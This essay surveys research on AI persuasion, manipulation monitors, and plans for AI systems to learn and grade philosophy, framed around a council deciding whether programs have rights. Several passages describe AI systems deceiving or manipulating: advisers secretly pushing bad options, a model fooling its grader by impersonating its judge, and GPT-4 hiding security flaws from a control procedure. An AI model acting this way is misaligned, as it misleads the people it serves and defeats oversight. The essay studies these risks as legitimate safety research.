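In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build resistance to persuasion by first meeting a weakened version of it, as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. The videos gave weakened examples of manipulation, such as scapegoating and false dichotomies.

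Evidence is mixed on whether such training helps people tell true claims from false ones. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite a reanalysis of training games that found players became more sceptical without becoming more discerning. Their experiment is close to Davidson's idea. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. They then taught these groups to some of their 749 American participants and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false.

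Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how believable various claims were. The full briefing widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). On unfamiliar topics, it widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). Belief in true claims did not fall, so any benefit came from doubting the false ones. Guo and colleagues did not test how long the benefit lasts.

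The reminder may be important. Guo and colleagues also taught the strategies to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model standing in for human readers. Without the reminder, the model's belief in true claims fell and its belief in false ones did not. With the reminder, its belief in true claims rose and its belief in false ones fell. The researchers did not detect the same problem in people.

They also tested Dearnaley's worry, again with simulated readers. An AI that knew the strategies wrote more believable falsehoods, with an average rating of 2.94 instead of 2.68, but briefing the readers more than cancelled the gain.

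This playbook would be less useful to the council. More than three-quarters of the claims that fact-checkers reviewed were false or misleading, so the playbook shows which strategies are common in misinformation, but not how much rarer they are in true claims. About 65% of the claims appealed to authority, for instance, but many true claims do too. The playbook's core strategies are fear, conspiracy and fabrication, and a careful forty-page argument about digital minds could persuade without them.

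### A second AI as adviser or opponent

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a "warden" AI that monitors a conversation and sends the user private notes when it detects possible manipulation. They had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with advice from an AI that was either helpful or secretly pushing a bad option. People chose the manipulative AI's option 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The warden also reduced the helpful AI's success, but only by 8.6 percentage points. It therefore weakened manipulation much more than helpful advice, even though it was a weaker model than the manipulator. The experiment measured decisions made during or just after the conversation.

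The warden did worst on hiring, where its 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. It tended to mistake honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. Philosophers spend much of their time weighing strengths and weaknesses in this way, so a warden might often raise false alarms. Participants were also given the facts they needed, such as the candidates' profiles, and the council has nothing comparable.

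An opponent that argues openly can change people's minds even if they dislike it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot that opposed their views less than other chatbots, but it shifted their opinions more. The study measured changes of opinion, which aren't necessarily improvements. An opponent that gives in may be worse than no opponent. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a study of 480 people in Japan, reports that people tend to go along when a second AI is persuaded.

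Fact-checking assistants have the longest measured effect, at two months in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiments on conspiracy theories. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI corrected particular beliefs without making people lastingly better at telling true from false. Fact-checking can also weaken belief in true claims. Guo and colleagues cite one evaluation in which it made people more sceptical in general, and another in which fact-checks by language models made people worse at judging headlines.

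### Rules a council could adopt now

The council could ask separate AI systems for the best case on each side. Judges in Arnesen, Rein and Michael's reading experiments did better with two opposing cases than with one. Keeping the systems separate prevents one from conceding to the other in front of the councillors. Another AI could look for arguments that nobody has raised. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that such a bot increased the number of distinct arguments in group discussions by about 8%, even when participants knew it was an AI. The study did not test whether the groups reached better conclusions.

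A word limit would leave less text in which a change of meaning could go unnoticed. It may also reduce the AI's persuasive advantage, which disappeared in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments when they limited the AI to human length and speed. The limit need not make a good argument much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that used about half as many words was not detectably worse at reducing belief in conspiracy theories.

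The council could also test its defences by mixing flawed arguments in with the real ones. Davidson suggests occasionally using AIs that try to deceive their overseers, to keep people alert. Someone could take a valid argument about digital minds, change the meaning of one word halfway through, and see whether the councillors or their warden notice. The tester can tell the councillors whether they missed the flaw without knowing whether the programs have rights, so they would get some of the feedback that helped the students. But this would train them only on flaws that people already know how to make.

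Finally, the council could wait and vote again before acting. The evidence for this is indirect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI had faded after five to ten months, so the conversation would have much less influence on a second vote after six months. Two weeks may be too short, since the changes in moral opinion that Teng and colleagues studied had not faded by then. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so waiting is a symmetric defence unless the councillors write down their reasons and spend the time testing them. Waiting would also harm the programs if they do have rights, though the council could reduce the harm by having the company store programs instead of deleting them until the second vote.

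## Training AIs in human-like philosophy and letting them grade their successors

The council's defences so far treat the AI as an advocate to guard against. Developers could instead try to build an AI that reasons about philosophy in ways the councillors would approve of if they had time to think them through. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes what such an AI would need and how developers might train it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but speaks only for himself. Much of the training relies on human examples and grading, but the AI's work may eventually become too advanced for people to grade. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger, suggests that each generation of AIs could then grade the next.

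### Extending a concept to new cases

Carlsmith concentrates on one part of philosophy, working out how familiar concepts apply to unusual cases. For example, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone then imagines a man who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most people would say he doesn't know the time. The philosopher must then change the definition or argue that the man does know the time.

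People can go back and forth between general principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A judgement about a case has some weight, but people may give it up if it conflicts with a principle they find more convincing. They may also prefer a principle because it is simple. Two people can do this carefully and still end up with different views.

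The councillors could try this on their own question. They believe that kicking a dog wrongs it and that unplugging a thermostat wrongs nobody, so they might adopt the principle that nobody can wrong something that feels nothing. Then someone reminds them of the person who has lost all feeling and is killed against their will. The councillors must either give up the principle or accept that the murderer did not wrong this person. Their choice will affect what they say about programs that have goals but perhaps no feelings.

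AI researchers have a similar problem, called out-of-distribution generalisation, when a system has to act in cases outside the range it learned from. Very capable AIs will have to apply concepts such as honesty in situations that no person has faced, and sometimes in decisions too complicated for people to follow. Carlsmith thinks they will need philosophy to do this well.

Carlsmith calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" instead of "correct" because he doubts that every philosophical question has a correct answer. People disagree, for instance, about whether medical experiments on pigs are wrong, and there may be no single right way to extend existing moral practice to that case. We might still want an AI to extend it in our way, simply because it is ours, even though we can't fully describe what our way is. Teaching an AI philosophy would then be more like bringing it up in a culture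 than teaching it mathematics. Carlsmith does not say whose philosophy the AI should learn, which he treats as the same problem as deciding whose values an AI should follow.

He also thinks people can exaggerate how much philosophy the first very capable AIs need. An AI doesn't need a sophisticated theory to know that its developers don't want it to kill people or lie about its motives. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, usually without serious consequences. Borderline cases often matter less, too. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but whatever makes the case unclear may also make it less important. This is less reassuring about the council's programs, because running on computers makes them an unusual case but doesn't obviously make their pain matter less, if they can feel it.

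### Why willingness may be harder than ability

Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it can do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it reasons that way when asked a question. An AI might be able to predict what the councillors would conclude after a year of careful thought and still write whatever will win their approval now.

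He expects capability to arrive eventually without special effort, because an AI better than people at everything will also be better at human-like philosophy. He considers disposition the main challenge, because an AI can know how people would reason without reasoning that way itself. He sees this as mostly the same problem as getting any other conceptual research from an AI that is capable of it, but gives two reasons why the problem might be worse for philosophy.

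The first is about objectivity. Perhaps any intelligent species would arrive at similar methods for judging whether a new technology is safe, because some methods predict accidents better than others. Training on other subjects might then push an AI towards good methods. If human ethics depends on quirks of human psychology, nothing would push the AI towards it in the same way. Carlsmith says it isn't totally clear to him why this would make the problem harder, though he can see some argument for it.

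The other reason is the lack of feedback. Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 yet, but researchers can practise on forecasts for next month. They have no such substitute in ethics. Researchers can measure whether philosophers agree, but they may agree on something false.

Wei Dai is less confident about capability. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he says that an AI may fail to learn important parts of human philosophy in time, even if it seems competent. He asks what would happen if AIs surpassed people in most fields while their philosophy remained poor or distorted, and thinks it would probably be too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way out: the AIs might realise that they were bad at philosophy and understand why this was dangerous. He expects them to lack that insight by default as well, although it may be easier to teach. Whether AI wisdom must lag behind coding, mathematics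 and science is also a topic of his interview in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*

Carlsmith agrees that timing matters. If people want help from AIs that are not yet superintelligent, they may have to teach those AIs philosophy deliberately instead of waiting for the ability to appear.

### An AI that does not want to manipulate anyone

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Suppose the council's AI sincerely wants to avoid manipulating the councillors, and can predict how they will react to anything it writes. They will vote for rights if it begins with a program's plea not to be deleted, and against if it begins with an engineer's diagram of how the program produces such pleas. Both openings are accurate, and however the AI chooses to begin, it can predict the effect on the vote.

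People agree that brainwashing is manipulation, but they have no settled view about emotional rhetoric. Parents and advertisers can partly predict how their children and customers will react. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to predict and control people's reactions far better, and people have little experience with influence on that scale.

The AI could ask the councillors what they would count as manipulation. Carlsmith gives three reasons why this may not work:

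- The situation may be too complicated to explain. He imagines a superintelligent AI whose influence works through a million bots and a data structure that no person could understand.
- There may be no time to ask.
- The question itself may steer the answer. If the AI asks, "Would you like to hear from the program whose life is at stake?", the councillors will say yes. If it asks, "May I make an emotional appeal?", they will say no. The AI knows both answers in advance, so it decides the matter when it chooses the wording.

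In a case this simple, the AI could show the councillors both wordings and tell them that their answers would differ. Harder cases may have hundreds of possible wordings, and the AI would have to choose which to show. At some point it must rely on its own understanding of manipulation. That understanding has to resemble ours closely, and the AI has to extend it to new cases as we would.

Carlsmith does not think an AI's concepts must match human ones exactly. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman version of honesty, and still behaves honestly whenever it matters. But small differences matter more in borderline cases, and an AI that talks to people all day will constantly meet borderline cases of manipulation. He thinks if AIs systematically manipulated people, it would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

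The problem is also hard to postpone. Carlsmith would leave some delicate questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until safe AIs can help people answer them. But those AIs will already be able to manipulate the people they work with. A commenter on the essay objects that a world with this problem would be "absurdly dangerous", and wonders whether Carlsmith would prefer to pause AI development but thinks a pause is impossible.

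### How developers would train it

Carlsmith proposes several methods that developers could combine. One is to collect examples of excellent human philosophy and train AIs on them. He is less interested in academic papers than in examples of people applying a principle to a new situation as it arises. A suitable example might be a surgeon deciding how to describe a risky operation to a frightened patient without pushing them either way. He would also train AIs in related skills, such as the logic of mathematicians, the calibrated judgement of good forecasters and the sensitivity to language that poetry requires.

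Expert philosophers would then grade the AI's reasoning, including reasoning they could not have produced themselves. Where experts can't judge it well, he would use scalable oversight methods such as debate.

Developers should also study how the training generalises. For example, they might train an AI on experts' judgements about salespeople and advertisers, then check whether it agrees with the experts about therapists and teachers. Carlsmith suggests letting AIs reflect on their own ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves in a contained setting, to see what views they end up with. Such tests could reveal a bad disposition early, but only in cases that people can still judge. Agreement about therapists would be weaker evidence that the AI would correctly judge a system that influences people through a million bots.

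Developers could also inspect how the AI reaches its answers. If they could see that it picked a premise because the councillors would like it, they would have direct evidence of a bad disposition, even if they couldn't tell whether the premise was true. Inspection would help less with an AI that reasons sincerely from a mistaken assumption.

Finally, Carlsmith wants AIs to help with all of this. Developers would first build AIs that don't go rogue, use them for research that experiments can check, and then use the results to improve the evaluation of philosophy. These AIs would help people improve the standard, whereas Adelstein's plan gives AIs a larger role by having them apply it themselves.

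### The escalating ladder

Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, sets out what he calls the escalating ladder. It is a guest post for Forethought, a research organisation, and the plan has four steps:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on their philosophical competence.
2. Developers train the AIs to earn better grades, until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
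3. These AIs grade the next generation of AIs.
4. That generation grades the one after it, and so on.

Letting AIs grade their successors depends on the generation-evaluation gap, which means that good work is easier to recognise than to produce. Adelstein points out that it is easier to recognise that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy as well as he did. If graders at every level can recognise work somewhat better than their own, each generation can be better than the last.

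Graders are supposed to reward skill, whether or not they agree with the conclusion. Otherwise the first philosophers would pass on their opinions. Adelstein allows an exception for conclusions, such as that the Earth is flat, that are so wrong that the reasoning must have failed somewhere. This is sensible, but it lets graders' opinions affect some of the grades, because philosophers disagree about which conclusions are that wrong.

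One example is functionalism, roughly the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. This view makes it easier to believe that computers could have minds. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman calls functionalism a "dead letter" that excitement about AI has revived. A reader replied that it was the most popular view in a large survey of philosophers. If these two graded an argument for the rights of digital minds, they might give it very different marks while both sincerely trying to ignore their own opinions.

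Adelstein thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, create AIs that answer the major questions of morality correctly. One of his reasons is that people already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. People gained this ability as a by-product of evolution, while developers would be aiming at philosophical ability more directly.

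He also considers whether an AI without feelings could understand why pain is bad. He says it might learn this from human writing, and that if it can't, people should create conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. That proposal wouldn't help the council, because the council would first have to know whether an AI is conscious, which is close to its original question.

A great deal could depend on how well AIs grade their successors. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Adelstein argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Before that, he wants evidence that the AIs are good at philosophy, perhaps from benchmarks and from surveys asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better than the best humans. He also wants the AIs to have made good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company.

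### Errors over ten handovers

Suppose each generation of AIs passes on the right standard for good philosophy with probability 95%, and that a lost standard never comes back. After ten handovers, the chance that the standard has survived is 0.95^10, or about 60%. After fifty, it is about 8%. Errors compound because a generation with the wrong standard uses it to grade the next.

The outcome is much better if later generations sometimes restore the right standard after it has been lost. The table shows the chance that the right standard is in place, depending on how often a handover restores it.

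| Chance that a handover restores a lost standard | After 10 handovers | After 50 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 8% |
| 5% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 81% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

So in the long run, even a modest chance of repairing errors matters more than the number of handovers. Repair could come from outside the ladder if human philosophers kept grading a sample of every generation's work, or if testers planted arguments with known flaws, as the council might do with its own members. But people can repair only the errors they notice, and after several handovers they may not understand the arguments well enough to notice any.

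The standard could also drift gradually. If each handover moves it one unit in a random direction, it will typically be about three units from where it started after ten handovers, because many of the moves cancel. If all graders share a bias that pushes every move in the same direction, it will be ten units away. For example, if philosophers slightly overrate long essays, the first AIs will learn to write them and may learn to overrate them too. This can start quickly, as Kenton and colleagues saw when their critic won debates by writing at great length.

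Adelstein suggests training several different AIs as graders and trusting them where they converge. How much this helps depends on how many answers are possible and whether the AIs make the same errors. Suppose two ladders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on the wrong one 16% of the time, so when they agree they are right about 69% of the time. With ten equally likely wrong answers instead of one, that would rise to about 96%, but the council's question about rights is a yes-or-no question. If the two ladders share all their errors, perhaps because they learned from the same texts, they will always agree and still be right only 60% of the time.

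They may also never converge. Kaufman argues that philosophers have disagreed credibly about every significant subject for millennia and always will. A reader calls this a selection effect, because questions that philosophers settle stop counting as philosophy. Whether matter consists of atoms, for example, was once a philosophical question and now belongs to physics. But physicists settled it with experiments, so it is a poor guide to the council's prospects. The same reader suggests that the rejection of slavery is permanent moral progress, but another warns that a moral consensus can quickly reverse.

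Adelstein admits that the ideal follower of Kant may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on total welfare. If so, grading for skill would never settle the choice between them. He hopes that enough skill in philosophy lets one see that certain moral theories are true, just as some competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true.

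Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubts that repeated self-evaluation works well enough for the ladder to succeed. He and Adelstein discussed this on Forethought's podcast, along with whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. Adelstein's post answers a similar worry by arguing that people can recognise better work than their own in other fields, and seemingly in philosophy, so it would be surprising if this ability abruptly stopped at some level. But the ladder can fail without an abrupt stop. In the first row of the table, graders are right 95% of the time at every level and still lose the standard in most ladders of fifty handovers.

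### Human judgement as the standard

Both plans begin with human philosophers, and Wei Dai objects to relying on them for several reasons. Their feedback is slow and expensive. Suppose a philosopher needs one day to grade a forty-page argument properly, and training requires 100,000 grades. At 250 working days a year, the grading would occupy 400 philosophers for a year.

Developers could save time by training an AI to imitate the philosophers' grades. But Wei Dai thinks that human evaluations are not safe against superhuman optimisation, and an imitation of them would be no safer. An AI that improves by earning high grades will find whatever fools the grader, as Kenton and colleagues' model did by impersonating its judge. When each AI grades its successor, every generation gets a new chance to exploit its grader. Carlsmith would respond with better oversight and inspection, but Wei Dai finds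 the public results of scalable oversight underwhelming so far and expects it to be especially difficult in philosophy.

He also points out that much human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree so much, even within a single tradition. Developers seemingly have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or have AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, perhaps with a compromise among them, and he finds none of these options attractive. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that the range could be very wide, since humans also produced worldviews like the Aztecs'.

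Adelstein describes a possible compromise for the case where there are no moral facts. If half of humanity would accept one moral theory after ideal reflection, 30% another and 20% a third, AIs would act as if those theories held seats in a parliament in those proportions, giving minority views some influence. But someone first has to predict what people would believe after ideal reflection, and people disagree about what ideal reflection is. For example, a Cartesian who reflected only with other Cartesians might never have changed his mind about animals.

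A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks it could be a mistake to make reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, and cites critics of the method including Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan. In 1974 Singer objected that many of our moral intuitions may be left over from discarded religions and old customs. If so, fitting those intuitions does not make a theory more likely to be true. McMahan sketches a foundationalist alternative, in which some moral beliefs support others without needing support from them in return.

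For the council, the danger is that an AI could make its beliefs perfectly consistent while keeping a prejudice about which things can suffer. Adelstein likewise says that reflection might only make beliefs more coherent and leave a wrong starting point in place. Carlsmith can reply that his definition doesn't require the method. He says only that philosophers typically work this way, and he allows them to discard intuitions. If people on reflection preferred McMahan's approach, an AI doing human-like philosophy should use it too. But the AI would still need some method for working out what people would prefer on reflection.

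### How well AI systems do philosophy now

Early results are now mostly of historical interest. According to the survey *From Text to Discovery* (2026), studies found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could write texts comparable to those of philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, particularly to non-specialists. Max Noichl was more sceptical in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024). The models he tried could repeat classic arguments but struggled to stay consistent through long ones, and they mostly produced stale commonplaces when he had them debate each other. He thought they were more useful for mapping what people had already written, and used GPT-4o to help extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI. He avoided predicting what later systems would be unable to do, and noted that OpenAI released a model that reasoned markedly better within weeks of his writing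 the essay.

The most relevant skill for the ladder is judging arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a test of this skill on philosophical arguments. Newer models generally judged better than older ones from the same company (GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1, for example), and larger models did better than smaller ones. The rankings gave no sign that safety training makes models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which philosophers need to do. Giving models a few worked examples made their reasoning more thorough and prevented some, but not all, of their failures. These results are encouraging for the first handover, but a test that scores models against existing ratings can't show whether a model has become better than the people or systems that supplied those ratings.

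*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill, with one task for how well models understand different views about what law is and another for how well they apply those views in legal reasoning. Such views can lead judges to different verdicts from the same statutes. This comes close to grading for skill instead of agreement, because a model can apply a legal philosophy well whether or not that philosophy is right.

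AI texts have done better in blind comparison than philosophers' opinions of AI would suggest. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) followed philosophers' views for three years. In blind reviews, AI texts improved quickly and eventually scored above the average for philosophy PhDs and professors on several dimensions. Over the same period, the philosophers became more critical of AI. They granted it was better at reproducing knowledge and at formal logic, but thought it fundamentally incapable of original insight. Adelstein, writing in 2026, still places current models below PhD students and above most undergraduates. These assessments are compatible if AI texts are clear and well organised but rarely contain an important new idea. Alternatively, the philosophers' opinions may not have kept up with the systems.

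Human graders may misjudge arguments. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people compared one text by an AI with one by a human. About 54% preferred the human text and about 25% the AI text, while most of the rest criticised both. Those who preferred the human text mistook its off-topic passages and missing logic for smooth, coherent reasoning. Those who thought the AI text at least as good failed to notice that some of its evidence was fabricated. Two texts are too few to show which kind of author argues better, but both groups made errors that would undermine this process at its first step.

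Hiding the author's identity would remove some of this bias and seems feasible. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people tried to tell whether a human or a language model had written a justification for a choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. However, blind grading would not help anyone notice fabricated evidence.

*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" working with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The article shows that Claude can do much of the work on a publishable paper under an expert's direction. Later generations in the ladder would have to do more, because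 they would have no expert directing them.

Some philosophers object to AI-written philosophy even if its arguments are good. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers use human effort as evidence that an article is worth taking seriously. They have more reason to take it seriously if a respected colleague chose every word than if the colleague merely approved an AI's draft. Readers with limited time need such evidence, and so does the council. But the argument is about which papers deserve attention, and a paper by an AI could still be right.

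Kaufman goes further. He thinks philosophy resembles literature because it expresses a particular person's outlook, and he doubts that software can help anyone understand beauty or obligation if it can't feel or care about anything. A reader replies that philosophers do accumulate results, even without agreeing on the truth. They know, for instance, that behaviourism, which explains mental states through behaviour, has trouble with imaginary people who feel pain but never show it. Finding such problems means trying many objections against many versions of a theory, and the reader expects AI to become superhuman at this. The council could then learn which arguments about digital minds fail and why, though it might still be left with several theories.

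Better evidence about current systems may arrive soon. Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest* reports that Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore have organised a contest for essays written primarily by AI. The announcement of the *AI Philosophy Competition* names David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and ten other philosophers as judges, with more to follow. Entrants may guide the AI to some extent but must explain how they produced each essay, so readers can see how much of the work people did. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January.

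## Shulman's proposal to choose reasoning methods by their record on checkable questions

The escalating ladder works only if someone can recognise good philosophy. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, also describes a plan that doesn't need anyone to grade philosophy. Developers give several AIs different rules for reasoning and see which produce the most correct answers in mathematics, science and forecasting. They then put philosophical questions to the AI with the best record. Adelstein calls this "the Carl plan", after Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how advanced AI could change society. He thinks the plan is arguably the most promising of its kind.

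Each set of rules is an epistemic constitution, which governs how an AI forms its beliefs. Constitutions might differ on how much weight to give intuitions, how much accuracy to give up for a simpler theory, and whether to trust intuitions about particular cases more than those about general principles.

### Shulman's own version

Adelstein's account is second-hand, but Shulman described a similar plan himself in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* credits him with many of its ideas and refers readers to that interview.

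Shulman starts from constitutional AI, a method in which Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language and an AI judges whether an answer follows them. He would do the same with rules of reasoning:

1. Researchers write down candidate rules. One might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Another might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political side.
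2. AIs follow different rules on questions with known answers, and researchers measure which rules make them more accurate.
3. Researchers keep as small and simple a set as possible, because a long enough rulebook could just list the answers its writers wanted.
4. They train an AI to deceive its judges while obeying every rule, to find out whether the rules can stop it.
5. They apply the rules that survive to harder questions, including philosophical ones.

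Shulman's evidence that one rule can make a large difference comes from scientific publishing. He says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and he says these studies hold up about as often as you would expect from their statistics.

The fourth step deals with Carlsmith's worry about disposition, since an AI with a good record might still write whatever pleases the council when nobody can check its answers. Shulman hopes for rules so strict that even a superintelligent AI could not get a lie past its judges while following them. He points to an early experiment by Redwood Research, in which GPT-4 tried to hide security flaws in code and the researchers made some progress in stopping it with their procedures. But those researchers could establish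 which programs contained a flaw, whereas in philosophy nobody could be sure whether an AI's attempt to deceive had failed.

Shulman's examples are mostly habits that scientists already recommend. Adelstein's constitutions differ on how far to trust intuition, which philosophers disagree about, so comparing their records on checkable questions is less likely to show which is better.

### Three constitutions and two possible futures

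Suppose developers test three AIs on 1,000 checkable questions. When an intuition about a particular case conflicts with a simple general rule, the first AI dismisses the intuition and the second gives up the rule. The third fits every observation exactly, however complicated its theory becomes.

The developers then ask which of two futures is better. In the small future, 10 billion people have wonderful lives, worth 100 units of welfare each. In the large one, 2 trillion people have lives barely worth living, worth one unit each.

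| Constitution | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Better future |
|---|---|---|
| Principles first | 840 | Large |
| Cases first | 838 | Small |
| Fit every observation | 710 | Not asked |

The principles-first AI adds up welfare and ranks the large future, with 2 trillion units, above the small one, with 1 trillion. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. The cases-first AI rejects this result, so it doesn't simply add up welfare. It might subtract five units from each life before adding, which gives the small future 950 billion and the large one minus 8 trillion. But this rule implies that creating people whose lives are only just worth living makes the world worse, which is also unwelcome. Arrhenius proved that every theory must accept some consequence of this kind.

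The developers can drop the third constitution, because a deficit of 130 questions is far too large to be chance. They have no such reason to prefer either of the other two. Suppose that on only 20 of the 1,000 questions one of those two AIs was right and the other wrong, with the principles-first AI right on 11 and the other on 9. Only those 20 questions help compare the two methods. If the principles-first AI were really right in 55% of such disagreements, the developers would need about 400 disagreements, and so about 20,000 questions, to clearly distinguish its lead from chance. They would still have learned only how to treat intuitions on checkable questions.

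Checkable questions can sometimes help indirectly. Adelstein notes that people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. Psychologists can test this, and if people misjudge large numbers elsewhere, their dislike of the large future is weaker evidence against it. But the cases-first AI could reply that people dislike the low quality of the lives rather than their number.

The council would split in the same way over the principle that nobody can wrong something that feels nothing. An AI that puts principles first might keep it, while one that puts cases first might reject it because it implies that nobody can wrong the person who has lost all feeling. The two AIs could then disagree about the programs despite having equally good records.

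Adelstein suggests combining the views of the AIs with the best constitutions, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each. The company that runs the programs could also draft a hundred constitutions with equally good records and show the council one that denies the programs rights. Shulman's demand for simple rules makes this harder, but both leading constitutions here are simple enough to state in one sentence.

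### Whether philosophy uses the methods of science

Adelstein admits that the right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for other questions. In science, it may mostly be a matter of preferring simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics it may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He still thinks the plan gets about as close to the right answers as people can get. A reader on Forethought's site objected that people could adjust for the differences between subjects and ask whether an AI's rules are plausible in themselves. Adelstein replied that he would add philosophical cases in which people are confident of the answer. The reader answered that this leaves open how to decide which philosophical answers count as right.

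Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than people suppose. According to an April 2026 forum post, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he considers philosophy a science but, like mathematics, not a natural one. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Theoretical physics, for example, might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. In his view, philosophers of knowledge study knowledge itself rather than the word, just as ornithologists study birds, and philosophy progresses through small contributions by thousands of people rather than through a few visionaries. The post concludes that if this is right, AIs that can do science can also do philosophy, and many copies could work on it at once.

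One argument for this view is that scientists also know things that nobody can check directly. An example from the discussion of Adelstein's post is stars that have moved beyond the edge of the observable universe. We are confident that they still exist because nothing in well-tested physics makes that edge special. One reader thinks ethics is no different, but nobody has a comparable theory that covers the rights of digital minds.

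Wei Dai doubts that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for science and philosophy. He argues that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to progress differently. Mathematics has formal logic and set theory. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. These accounts are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. Williamson's supporters, who see philosophy as just another science, need to explain why people understand its methods so much less well.

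Dai also has some evidence from experience. When someone pointed out that he is good at both cryptography and philosophy, which suggests a shared ability, he replied that many people are far better than he is at technical work but much worse at philosophy. If that is common, choosing reasoners by their technical record would often pick poor philosophers.

Another reply to the forum post mentions Newcomb's problem, in which you may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. People who take only the closed box usually leave richer, as some defenders of taking both admit. These defenders still think taking both is rational, because the predictor has already made its choice and you can't change it. Scoring constitutions by their winnings would favour taking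 only the closed box, but people who defend taking both would reject that test.

The post's author leaned towards Williamson six months earlier but now thinks, without confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right. Shulman's plan can partly work even if Dai is right. A rule against shifts of meaning should help in any subject, and so should a rule to imagine that the conclusion favoured the other side. A council could adopt both without a theory of philosophical method. Davidson's detectors might also help in any subject. A rule about how far to trust intuitions is much less likely to carry over to philosophy, and it is the rule on which the two leading constitutions differ.

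### Tests on questions that people have settled

Researchers could measure how well a rule carries over to philosophy by trying it on philosophical questions that people have settled. Most current models were trained on the answers, so a fair test would need a model trained only on texts from before the questions were settled. Shulman suggests a similar test in science, asking whether an AI with all the data available in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics.

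A philosophical version could use the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which most philosophers gave up after Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Researchers would train a model only on texts from before 1963, ask it whether the theory is true, and see which constitutions led it to a counterexample. They would have to choose the texts carefully, because Bertrand Russell published a similar example, about a stopped clock, in 1948.

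Shulman presents his test as something researchers could do, and Adelstein's post gives no results from tests of either kind.

Such tests would give few independent results. Shulman points out that an AI trained on the right answers about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible. Developers could get millions of separate results about people's love lives, but not about the history of ideas. If philosophers agreed on 20 settled questions, a constitution that got 15 right would not be clearly better than one that got 12, since chance could easily produce that gap.

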